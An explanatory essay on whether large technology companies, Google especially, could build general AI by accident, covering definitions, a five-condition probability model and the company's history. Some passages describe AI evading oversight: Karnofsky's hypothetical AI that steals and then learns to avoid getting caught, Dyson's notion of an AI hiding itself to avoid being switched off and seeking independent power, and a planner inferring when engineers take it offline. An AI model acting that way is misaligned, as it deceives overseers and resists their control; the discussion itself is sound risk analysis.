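# Accidental artificial general intelligence at large technology companies

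## What an accidental AGI would be, and what would have to happen

Accidental artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical event in which a company produces a machine with human-level general intelligence without aiming for it, expecting it or preparing for it. Discussion has centred on large technology companies because they own enormous amounts of computing hardware that many of their teams can use. There were early rumours of a secret AGI project at Google. Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, attributed them partly to the company's money, its computers and its hiring of AI PhDs.

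Suppose four engineers in the advertising department of a rich company want to predict which ads people will click. Their manager lets them use idle machines. They take a learning method from a published paper, enlarge their model as long as its predictions keep improving, and leave it running over a holiday. Predicting clicks very well takes some grasp of what people read, want and believe, and the resulting program can also write software, plan a project and argue a legal case. The engineers see that the click rate has gone up and put the program into service.

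The ad program is one of several candidates in *AI origin question*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Others are an improved voice assistant, a program that makes viral music videos and a program that trades stocks. One participant thought the stock-trading program would most need general intelligence, since it would have to judge whether a nanotechnology company's plans were realistic, while the ad program would only have to make nanotechnology sound interesting.

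### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined the term in 2002 for a book title, to distinguish the old goal of building a thinking machine from programs that solve one kind of problem.

Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires human-level intelligence in "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, while *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024) requires it in "almost any" such task, a much stricter standard. There is no agreed test, and the people trying to build AGI keep redefining it, as Fortune's *What is AGI* (2024) observed. *AI Is Evolving*, an essay in the magazine Noema, suggested that AGI may already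 exist and that people keep changing the criteria. A team with no test for AGI could therefore create it without knowing.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. 20 percent time is Google's policy of letting engineers spend about a fifth of their working time on projects they choose. It matters here because it could produce projects that no manager planned.

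### What "accident" can mean

The ad program is a case of *unintended AGI*: the project that produced it was trying to do something else.

In *unforeseen AGI*, the makers want AGI, but it arrives earlier than they expected or in a different project. For example, a laboratory might think AGI is ten years away when a small group there trains a model to check mathematical proofs, using a new way of generating practice problems, and finds that the model can handle medicine and engineering as well. The computer scientist Jeff Clune described something close to this in *AI-GAs* (2019), which is about "AI-generating algorithms", programs that would design their own learning systems and training tasks. The researcher would start this process instead of building the AI part by part. The process might achieve little for a long time and then improve suddenly once someone combined the right components,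 even with no more computing power than before. Clune wrote that the first scientist to succeed might not know it until afterwards. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, though he did not rule out a sudden jump.

*Unprepared-for AGI* need not be a surprise. A company could announce a date for AGI, meet it, and still have no working plan for the dangers. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical case. The companies in it build powerful AI on purpose and test it for safety, but they only deal with problems as they appear. When an AI steals money to meet its targets, they train it not to steal, and then detect fewer thefts because the AI has learned to avoid getting caught.

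These are easy to confuse, and an argument can refute one without affecting the others. A commenter in *AI origin question* objected that if people knew enough to make an ad program generally intelligent by mistake, they would know enough to build AGI on purpose, so somebody would probably do it deliberately first. I think this is a good objection to unintended AGI, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory that wants AGI and gets it early, or gets it on schedule with no plan.

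The person who had started the discussion asked in reply whether someone wouldn't have used the knowledge to make a lot of money before anyone could tell that it was enough for AGI. By that reasoning, unintended AGI is still possible, but only if people use the knowledge commercially before they understand what it makes possible.

Yampolskiy (2015) uses "mistake" in another sense. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* sorts AI systems by how they become dangerous, and its "by mistake" category covers bugs, badly weighted objectives and goals at odds with human values. An AGI that a company built on purpose could still fall into that category.

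### Five conditions

The full scenario, in which the ad team's program is unintended, unnoticed and uncontrolled, needs five things to hold at once.

1. **The hardware suffices.** What counts is the training compute that a side project can actually get, which may be a small part of what the company owns.
2. **People can find the method without research aimed at AGI.** It has to turn up in work on ads, translation or games, or lie unrecognised in a published paper.
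3. **A project with another purpose runs the method at scale.** Somebody has to spend the compute, and an ordinary project has a reason to stop once its own numbers are good enough.
4. **Nobody recognises the result in time,** meaning before the system does something that people cannot undo.
5. **No safeguards are in place.** Limits on what any new program can reach, or tests that every model must pass before release, could contain a system whose abilities nobody had guessed.

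The condition about method is the most disputed. Voss and Jovanović argue that AGI needs work directed at it from the start, with a theory of cognition and a plan, and that very little AI research qualifies. They also suspect that hardware is no longer the main obstacle, so on their view a company could have more than enough computing power and still never reach AGI by accident. Their argument deserves somewhat less weight because Voss works at an AI company, AIGO.ai, and the paper recommends their own rival approach. In *AI-GAs*, Clune similarly doubted that any amount of compute spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly produce a sentient machine. But sentience is different from general intelligence, and text generation has since become central to the work of companies that seek AGI. It may be clear only in hindsight which research was "aimed at AGI".

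The closest published model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers developed for nuclear safety. It starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur, an OR gate that any one of them will do. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global disaster. Six conditions meet at the top:

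- such an AI is possible;
- humans build the first version;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

Their tree starts with a project to build the AI, because such a system will presumably not "spontaneously materialize out of thin air". But one of its lower branches allows for AGI that emerges from a network, such as the Internet. The tree also covers spare machines under "hardware overhang", where an AI takes off quickly because plenty of hardware is already available to it. The five conditions for an accident mostly concern an earlier stage (how the system comes to exist and whether anyone notices) and do not extend to catastrophe.

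### How the conditions multiply

Since all five must hold, the probability of the whole is a product:

$$P(\text{all}) = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\,P(C_3 \mid C_1,C_2)\,P(C_4 \mid C_1,C_2,C_3)\,P(C_5 \mid C_1,\ldots,C_4)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The figures below are invented and only show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Judged alone | Judged given the rows above | The same, if a deliberate project probably comes first |
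|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware suffices | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Method found without aiming at AGI | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Project with another purpose runs it | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Nobody recognises it in time | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| No safeguards | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| **Product** | **0.15%** | **2.4%** | **0.1%** |

Multiplying separate estimates for each condition gives about a 1 in 670 chance that all of them are met. Taking the other conditions into account when estimating each one raises the result to about 1 in 40, with the same starting figure for hardware.

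There are reasons to expect the conditions to occur together. With more hardware, builders can rely more on brute force and need less understanding, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. So enough hardware also makes people more likely to find the method without looking for it. A team that wasn't trying to build AGI has little reason to test for it. If nobody notices it, nobody will activate a safeguard that depends on a warning, which is why the last figure rises to 90 percent.

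The dependence can also push the product below the naive estimate, as the right-hand column shows. If hardware is plentiful and the method is easy, a team that wants AGI and has a bigger budget will probably build it before the ad department does. This is the LessWrong commenter's objection, expressed as a number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, for a total of under 2 percent. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first assumed, so the later probabilities should be higher. *Multiple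 stage fallacy* adds that a motivated sceptic can always list more stages. In the accident scenario, someone could split "nobody recognises the result" into the engineers, their manager, the security team and the first users, put 50 percent on each, and make the danger look very small.

These problems don't make it wrong to multiply probabilities, but better arithmetic won't supply the probabilities to multiply. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because too many quantities were highly uncertain. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios, or even for systematically comparing the scenarios' importance.

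### When AGI is the stated goal

The original worry was about a company whose business was something other than AGI, but several of the richest companies now say they are trying to build it. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said of the company's main AI model, "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI" (VentureBeat, *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance*). AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) listed Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek as having the same aim.

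If Gemini became AGI, it could not be unintended, because Google is trying to build AGI. An AGI could now be accidental in this sense only if it came from a side project at a company pursuing AGI, or from a company that has large data centres but is not pursuing AGI. A side project would also have to reach AGI before the company's main effort, which will usually have far more compute.

The other two senses of accidental AGI are still possible, and they need fewer conditions. A deliberate project does not have to find its method by luck or run it under another heading, so those two rows of the table do not apply. The remaining conditions concern whether the hardware is sufficient, whether the company recognises what it has, and whether its safeguards work. Unprepared-for AGI does not depend on recognition either, since a company can know exactly what it has built and still lack a plan.

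The companies' own statements are least settled on timing. In May 2025 Brin and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI around 2030, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that a year later Hassabis said AGI could come in four years "or even sooner", and that society had only a few years left to prepare. A laboratory that plans around such a forecast can still reach AGI before it finishes its safety work, because the forecast sets no earliest date.

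## What Google's leaders, its visitors and surveyed experts have said

In October 2000, when Google had about a quarter of the search market, co-founder Larry Page told an interviewer that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He said a perfect search engine would have to understand the whole web and know exactly what the user wanted. In May 2002 Page told an audience at Stanford University that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to *Google Speaks*, a book about Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin. Computer scientists use that term for a problem that takes human-level intelligence to solve.

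Page returned to the idea at a company conference in London in May 2006. He said search was only about 5 percent of the way there, and that "some people could call" the ultimate search engine artificial intelligence. He refused to predict when Google would have one. The wording is secondhand, since Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind* took it from another blog and its writer could not get the video of the talk to play.

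Page thought Google's engineers could keep improving search until it eventually became AI, with no need for a separate AGI project. This is close to the accident scenario because search is an ordinary product with its own commercial purpose, but Page expected the result. If search had become AGI sooner than he thought, the AGI would have been unforeseen but hard to call unintended.

Page went further in February 2007, when he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Francisco that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence and to do it on a large scale", and that it was closer than people thought. *Larry Page Speaks About Marketing Great Ideas* (2007), a post on an unofficial blog about Google, has the quotation. *Google Speaks* has a longer version, in which Page predicted that AI would need a lot of computation and not especially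 clever algorithms, partly because the human genome is so small. He gave no team, budget or date in either version. The Register's report on the speech, *Larry Page unweaves the rainbow his coloured balls* (2007), covers his opinions on high schools, elevators and solar power but doesn't mention the AI remark.

### AI that emerges by itself

Others were already suggesting that AI might appear at Google without anybody designing it. In *Larry Page on AI* (2007), the journalist John Battelle recalled that his book about the company had explored whether AI might emerge in Google's network if the company applied brute computation to a comprehensive enough collection of information. He admitted that he tended "toward the mystic" on the subject. A reader replied that a huge amount of information does not make intelligence.

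The historian of technology George Dyson visited Google, where an employee told him that the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Building Out Artificial Intelligence?* (2006). CNN Money's *Google Is God* (2006), a speculative history of the company's future, quotes Dyson's suggestion after the visit that Google might already be a machine more intelligent than people could understand.

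In a passage that Rough Type reprinted, Dyson also doubted that a true AI would reveal itself, since people might then try to switch it off. He suggested looking instead for unexplained wealth, an insatiable demand for storage and processing, an effort to secure an independent power supply, and above all a circle of cheerful, well-fed people around the machine. A profitable internet company with large data centres and free staff meals would show most of these signs with or without an AI, so finding them at Google would be very weak evidence that it had one.

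None of these passages from Dyson, Battelle's post or Goertzel's post about a secret AGI at Google mentions 20 percent time. Its connection to accidental AGI is an inference from how the policy worked. According to TechRadar's *Google's special development weapon*, anyone at Google could use the time to test a new idea, and engineers who liked the same idea could pool their hours until it grew into a project. Such a group could work on a general learning program before any manager had asked for one. Battelle instead imagined an intelligence arising from the company's whole network rather than from the work of a particular group.

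### Goertzel's visit

Ben Goertzel gave a talk on AGI at Google at the end of May 2007. Beforehand, he told Peter Norvig, the company's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, that some people he knew suspected Google of having a top-secret AGI project. Norvig joked about this when he introduced the talk.

In Goertzel's paraphrase, Page asked Norvig whether they should be doing something about "strong AI", an older name for human-level machine intelligence. Norvig agreed and opened the project-planning software. It didn't go far enough into the future, so he wrote scripts to extend it and entered "human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

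Goertzel took the date in Norvig's joke half seriously, though he also suspected that setting it 23 years away was a way of leaving the problem to somebody else. The date probably wasn't a forecast, since a person who spoke to Norvig at a conference in 2012 remembered him saying AGI was a few centuries away. The joke is better evidence of attitudes at Google in 2007, when Norvig, its research director, could treat the idea of an AGI project as funny in front of his own staff.

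Goertzel also drew on conversations with research staff and with a friend who had interviewed for a job at Google and found the interviewers more interested in his programming than in his research. He concluded that the company was not making any serious effort at AGI. He thought he could be wrong only if dozens of scientists were very good actors or the project was in some remote office unknown to headquarters staff, and he rated both as pretty unlikely. He disclosed that he ran a small AGI company, Novamente, and preferred not to have Google as a competitor.

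This is hard to reconcile with what Page had said three months earlier. Page and Goertzel may have meant different things by AI. When a reader pointed out that Google's internal papers listed having the world's top AI laboratory as a goal, Goertzel answered that in practice this meant narrow AI, programs that each solve one kind of problem. Page's "some people" may have been working on translation or speech recognition. Or Page may have meant human-level AI and been thinking of a few researchers whose work Goertzel would not have called a serious effort.

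Norvig's and Goertzel's statements are fairly good evidence that Google had no large, deliberate AGI project in 2007, because such a project needs staff, machines and somebody's approval, and a director of research would normally know about it. They are much weaker evidence against unintended AGI. The four engineers in the ad department would not have described their click predictor as an AGI project, so Norvig could have honestly said, while it was running, that Google wasn't building AGI.

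### What had surprised Norvig

That September, Norvig gave the opening talk on the second day of the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported that about 600 people met there to discuss machines more intelligent than humans. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, a blog post by a member of the audience, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Norvig after the talk whether any emergent property of Google's massive systems had come as a surprise. An emergent property arises from many simple parts interacting, without anyone having designed it.

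Farber (2007) recorded Norvig's answer in *Singularity Summit 2007*. Norvig said that everyone had been surprised at how "game theoretic" the work was. Google's engineers had thought of themselves as observers who copied and indexed the web. But the people who run websites want to rank higher, so they study what Google does and change their pages. Google responds, and they change their pages again. Norvig called this co-evolution. He also mentioned unexpected behaviour in how computers communicated at a low level, for example in balancing bandwidth between network switches.

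Neither case involved a program acquiring an ability that nobody gave it. The web's behaviour came from people outside the company pursuing their own interests, and the trouble with the switches was of a kind that happens in any large network. Brooks's question was open enough that Norvig could have mentioned, say, a translation system that had unexpectedly learned arithmetic. His not mentioning one is some evidence that he knew of no such case. But he could report only what people had noticed, and he was answering off the cuff, years before Google trained its large language models.

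His talk had been about why AGI would not arrive suddenly. He called the singularity "a period, not a point". He had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous" and found that researchers had been claiming breakthroughs at about the same rate since 1968. He took this as a sign that the field was not on the verge of something big, though it may only show that academics always describe their work as new.

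Norvig also listed what an AGI would need:

- probabilistic first-order logic, which is a way to reason about objects and their relations when the facts are uncertain;
- representations in layers, so that a system can go from pixels to lines to faces to people in a crowd;
- learning that works over both of these;
- a lot of data, continuous updating and efficiency.

According to Farber's report, Norvig also thought that people would recognise AGIs only with some hindsight. If he was right, a gradual arrival gives less protection than it seems to, because people would have more time to notice AGI but no particular event would force them to. His own list illustrates the difficulty. Large language models do learn layered representations from a lot of data, but nobody builds probabilistic first-order logic into them. A manager who used the list to check for AGI would have been waiting for a component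 that the most capable systems of the 2020s do without.

In March 2010 Norvig answered questions from Reddit users in an interview. *Director of Research at Google and AI genius* (2010), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, links to it. Viewers who discussed the interview elsewhere understood him to mean that nobody at Google worked on AGI as such, although researchers there were working on two of the components he listed. One viewer thought Norvig would eventually assign people to the whole problem.

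### Moshe Looks

A year later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported work on AI risk, gave a different account. In a phone call in May 2011 he called Moshe Looks "the lead AGI developer at Google" and said that the company "actually is working on AGI". The quotations come from Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a paraphrased transcript that both men edited. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might, within a few years, find something that changed everyone's opinion about the nature of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google.

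Tallinn did not work at Google, but independent sources support part of what he said. The Lifeboat Foundation's short biography *Dr. Moshe Looks* describes Looks's research at Google as program induction (getting a computer to write programs from examples of what they should do) and artificial general intelligence. *Program Representation for General Intelligence* (Looks and Goertzel, 2009), which is listed on Google's research website, presents its proposal as part of "ongoing work towards artificial general intelligence". Goertzel co-wrote it with Looks, a Google employee, two years after deciding that Google had no serious AGI effort. Google also hosted AGI-11, a conference for researchers working directly on AGI, at its Mountain View headquarters in 2011.

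None of this shows how many people worked with Looks or how much computing power they had. The title "lead developer" suggests a team, but in October 2012 a well-informed LessWrong user wrote that Google didn't have an AGI team. At an Oxford conference in January 2011, Looks gave a modestly titled talk, "Mid-term Prospects for Machine Intelligence". Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, gave that day's talk on building AGI, according to the conference programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011).

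Google probably had one or a few researchers who cared about AGI, and no programme to build it. If so, Norvig and Tallinn could both have been roughly right, and outsiders could not settle the matter by asking whether Google had "an AGI project", because the answer depended on how much work counted as one. A small group like this could produce unforeseen AGI, but not unintended AGI, since its members were pursuing it. At least one of them, Looks, had also thought about the dangers. Tallinn quoted him telling the Oxford audience that AI developers really should listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that he was right.

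### Buying an AGI company

Goertzel ended his 2007 post by predicting that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it. He thought the culture of a company built on code and data was wrong for AGI.

In early 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Hassabis had co-founded with Shane Legg and others to build AGI. The news prompted a LessWrong discussion titled *Google may be trying to take over the world*. The first poster asked whether anyone had talked to Google about not killing all humans "by sheer accident". One participant hoped that Google would assign DeepMind's programmers to self-driving cars, keeping them from working on AGI.

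Others took comfort from press reports that DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but they disagreed about what the board was for. One guessed that it would handle everyday matters, such as ensuring that searches for medical advice did not favour drug companies that paid Google. Another knew that researchers at Oxford had talked to DeepMind about safety standards, but had not spoken to the board and couldn't say how serious it was. The reported demand suggests that DeepMind's founders were thinking about the dangers of their work in 2014, but the reports that participants passed on did not mention any power to stop a project.

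Goertzel's prediction was about half right. Google bought DeepMind for its AGI effort, but DeepMind had researchers and a goal at the time, not a working AGI, and Google paid for the attempt to build one. Fortune (2021) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had by then put billions of dollars into DeepMind and billions more into Google Brain, its own AI group.

Google's leaders talk about AGI very differently now than when Norvig made his spreadsheet. In 2025 Brin wrote to the staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google had all the ingredients to win, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. That April, DeepMind researchers wrote in a paper on the dangers of AGI that it could arrive by 2030, according to Nolan (2025), *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. The joke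 had, by coincidence, used the same year. In August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, and Google's leaders signalled that AGI was within reach, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Both the old caution and the new confidence should be discounted somewhat. In 2007 Page complained that AI had an unfairly bad reputation, and a research director had little to gain by promising a thinking machine. In 2025 an executive who expected AGI soon could use the forecast to motivate staff and impress investors. Brin's memo was meant to make people work harder, so it is solid evidence of Google's goal but much weaker evidence of how soon Google will reach it.

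The people involved may not agree on whether AGI already exists. The makers of a podcast titled their interview with Norvig *AGI Is Here*, which may overstate his opinion, while Google's leaders were still describing AGI as something to come. If one well-placed person can think that AGI exists while another thinks it is years away, a company cannot count on its experts to raise the alarm together.

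### What surveyed experts expect

Surveys don't rely on one company's employees. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, published a report that included a survey of 475 of them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means using the same methods with bigger models, more data and more training compute.

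The ad team in the original scenario did exactly this. About 361 of the 475 researchers would presumably have expected the team to produce only a very good click predictor. That expectation counts against the second of the five conditions, which is that people can find the method without research aimed at AGI.

But the survey was about current approaches, and an accident could also come from a new one. Clune's scenario, in which a researcher combines the right components and the system suddenly improves, is compatible with the majority's view. If scaling is insufficient, AGI will require a new idea, and we can't infer from the survey whether that idea will come from an AGI laboratory or from a team working on translation. The remaining 114 researchers did not call success by scaling unlikely, and they are a large minority on a question where being wrong could have serious consequences. The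 survey is also more than a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field.

A survey of expected dates would not give a probability for unintended AGI either. Suppose forecasters were asked when most experts would agree that AGI exists. If a click predictor in an advertising department became generally intelligent in 2030 and nobody recognized it as AGI until 2035, a forecaster who answered 2035 would be right.

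## The arguments for and against an accident

Larry Page predicted in 2007 that AI would take a lot of computation and not much cleverness, because he guessed that the brain's programs "probably aren't that complicated". He told an audience in San Francisco that human DNA is about 600 megabytes when compressed, which is smaller than Linux or Windows, and that this includes the instructions for "booting up your brain". James Bowery transcribed this part of the talk in *Google Founder* (2007), a discussion among followers of the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia as much as possible.

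An accident would be much easier if a simple program were enough for general intelligence. A team working on ads could conceivably find a short program by chance, and a rich company already has the computers to run it. If the program has to be long and intricate, idle computers won't help the team much.

### The 600-megabyte brain

Page's number is about right. DNA has four letters, so each position in the sequence carries up to 2 bits, and one copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion positions:

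$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

Much of the genome is repetitive, so compression could plausibly save another 23 percent, reducing the total to 600 megabytes. The part that concerns the brain must be even smaller.

The genome is too small to list the brain's wiring. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who questioned Norvig at the Singularity Summit, puts the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion (Brooks, 2017). With 6.2 billion bits, the genome has one bit for every 16 neurons, and each neuron has a great many connections. The genome can therefore hold only rules for growing a brain and for changing it in response to experience.

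This partly supports Page. He had in mind roughly this kind of program, a compact learning rule plus a great deal of experience, and he thought the web came close to containing everything it would need to know. But the 600 megabytes measure only the genome. Bowery pointed out that children use their genes to learn a language, then use the language to learn what earlier generations worked out by trial and error. A person who grew up without language or that knowledge would have the same genome but far fewer abilities. Page's figure also leaves out the living cell needed to read the genome, much as a program needs a computer to run it.

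A short program can also take a great deal of computation to find. A random 10-byte key takes up no more space than a ten-letter word, but a machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 38,000 years to try them all. A key is an extreme case because a nearly correct guess doesn't help find it, whereas evolution could keep a slightly better brain and engineers can keep a slightly better model. Even with that advantage, evolution took more than three billion years. Bowery thought the most compact encoding of human knowledge might likewise run quickly but take huge computing resources and a lot of human analysis to write.

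People can have a complete description of a system without being able to use it. When Brooks wrote his essay, biologists had known the full wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, for about thirty years. The project to simulate the worm from the bottom up was, by its own account, not yet half finished.

Matt Mahoney, who took part in the same discussion as Bowery, agreed with Page and gave an example of what brute force could do. A program that has to judge whether a sentence makes sense could analyse its grammar and meaning, or it could look for the same string of words in a large collection of text. With 1 gigabyte of text, about as much as an average person encounters, it will rarely find a match longer than three words. With 10 terabytes it can match about five. Mahoney offered this as progress, but the two extra words took 10,000 times as much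 text, or a factor of 100 per word. At that rate, matching ten words would take a hundred billion terabytes. Bowery replied that lookup tables would never give Page his perfect search engine unless they came from some compact theory of the text.

Large language models, which came later, partly support both men's views. They need enormous amounts of computation, as Page predicted. But they work because they learn patterns that apply to sentences nobody has written before, which a table of matching strings can't do.

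In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks thought it unlikely that more computation would "just magically" lead to machines that understand the world. He compared the problem to flight. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century, but researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT had only recently got one to land on a branch as a bird does. Faster computers helped by running the mathematical software, but the researchers still had to work out the equations for a stalling wing.

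In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that faster processors won't produce knowledge, because people gain knowledge by framing explanations and testing them against reality, and the pace of events in the world limits how fast they can do that. This seems right for new science, but it is less convincing for AGI, because people have already written down much of what a lawyer or a programmer needs to know.

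The genome is a decent reason to think that AGI doesn't need an enormous hand-written program, but the right small program could still be hard to find. About the only support Page's argument gives for an accident is that spare hardware lets a team try methods that would be hopeless on a small budget.

### Building without understanding

Writing in the same year, Goertzel thought Google had the wrong strengths for building AGI. He wrote that it hired great coders, and that being a great AGI theorist was not enough to get a job there. Its approach to AI relied on text, ad clicks and map data. Goertzel considered AGI "a deep conceptual problem" that had more to do with understanding cognition than with code or data. A friend of his predicted that Google would produce a "cute toolbox" of smart algorithms based on masses of raw data, which would be interesting but far from AGI.

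Goertzel claimed that a team that put code and data ahead of the nature of thought would not end up with AGI. He still saw a use for data, and his own company planned to start its systems in virtual worlds such as Second Life and give them Wikipedia later. If he was right, unintended AGI is close to impossible, since an advertising team has no theory of cognition and no reason to want one.

One of his readers pointed out that Google's translation program, given a sentence about a boat going through a lock, had used the Spanish word for a door lock. The reader reasoned that if Google were working on AGI, its translations would show some grasp of context. This was a fair test at the time, but language models now usually choose the right word in such a sentence. Engineers achieved this by training large networks to predict text, without explicitly teaching them about canals or settling what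 understanding is.

An older argument against Goertzel's position is that evolution produced human beings without understanding anything or aiming to produce intelligence, so understanding can't be strictly necessary. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) quotes a related suggestion about planning from Yudkowsky, that explicit pursuit of goals may be a default result of "optimizing anything hard enough". Natural selection optimised for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced creatures that make plans.

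The ad team's engineers optimise for clicks and evolution optimised for offspring, and in both cases general intelligence would be a side effect. But other species were under the same pressure to reproduce, and nearly all of them, including beetles, ferns and bacteria, did well without anything like human intelligence. If evolution is the model, optimising hard for one thing usually produces a specialist. There is also a selection effect, because only a species intelligent enough to ask the question can observe that evolution produced it, and that would be true even if this happened on one planet in a billion. So evolution shows that a blind process can produce general intelligence, but not that it does so often or at a price a company could afford.

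Language models are better evidence because companies have recently built and paid for them. A model trained to predict the next piece of text can translate, write software and discuss a contract, though nobody programmed those skills individually and researchers still disagree about how the models do it. This is strong evidence against Goertzel's expectation that code and data would lead only to narrow tools. He could reply that the models aren't AGI yet and that the conceptual part is exactly what they lack. Most of the researchers in the AAAI survey would agree that scaling alone won't supply it. He may be right, but code and data have produced much more capable systems than he expected in 2007.

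Language models less clearly support the idea of an accident. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of these models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. That is close to the second of the five conditions, in which people find the method while working on something else. But companies that sought general ability then deliberately took up the design, trained ever larger versions of it and tested them on school exams, programming problems and much else, although they didn't know how the abilities would arise.

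Goertzel conflated not understanding intelligence with not aiming at it, because he assumed that aiming at AGI meant having a theory of how the mind works. Someone can aim at AGI without such a theory, as a plant breeder who knows no genetics can aim at sweeter apples, by making many attempts and keeping what works. The breeder may be surprised by what grows but still knows to test it for sweetness.

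In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, an essay on the history of the field, Brooks wonders whether humans are intelligent enough to understand or build an artificial mind at their own level. He meant this as a reason for modesty about AGI. If people can't understand such a mind but can still train one, they can reach AGI only through methods whose results nobody can fully predict. Unforeseen AGI would then be more likely, even if unintended AGI were not, which would make the distinction between them more important.

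### General ability as a by-product

Carlsmith's report is the most careful treatment of whether a system could become a planner even if nobody wanted it to. It focuses on agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective. Strategic awareness means, roughly, understanding a situation well enough to see ways to gain power in it.

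He describes several ways in which these could appear without anyone intending them. Training a system hard on a task that doesn't seem to involve planning, such as predicting text, might produce internal computation that does plan, and the designers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer something strategically important from seemingly harmless information. For example, an ad program could conceivably work out from gaps in its logs when engineers take it offline. And several simple systems, none of which plans on its own, might interact in a way that amounts to planning.

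The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real case of trading programs interacting in a way that nobody intended, but it gives little support to this last idea. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, cites the crash, in which stock-trading programs from many companies knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Together, the programs behaved less sensibly than a competent trader would have, and people were able to repair the damage afterwards. Complicated systems often behave in ways their owners don't expect, but it is rare for them to become cleverer unexpectedly.

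Carlsmith puts more weight on another reason to expect planning systems: they would be useful, so people would build them on purpose. He adds that planning is more likely to emerge as a by-product where it is useful, because training tends to produce whatever helps. He also warns against assuming that a task requires an ability just because humans use it for that task. He thinks such predictions have a poor record. For example, people might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the video game StarCraft, but it's unclear whether the successful program had any.

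That warning applies to the ad team. Predicting clicks *very* well may take some understanding of what people want and believe, but a program can probably get most of the way with simpler patterns, such as people who have just looked at tents clicking on sleeping bags. The engineers would only get general intelligence if simpler methods stopped producing improvements, more generality raised the click rate, and the team were still paying for improvements by then. The ad team's model would also have much narrower data than a language model, which learns from text about nearly everything. It would be hard to learn contract law, for example, from a log of who clicked on what.

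Another of Carlsmith's arguments seems more relevant to real companies. Sometimes the cheapest way to make what people want also produces something they didn't ask for. In his example, if flammable wood were the only wood, or the cheapest, manufacturers would have an incentive to make flammable tables even though no customer wanted flammability. General ability might arise the same way, since training one broad system and adapting it to many tasks may be cheaper than automating each task separately. An ad team could then end up with a generally intelligent program because it was trying to save money. But in that case the team would most likely adapt a model that somebody else had made general on purpose, and the original model would be the first AGI.

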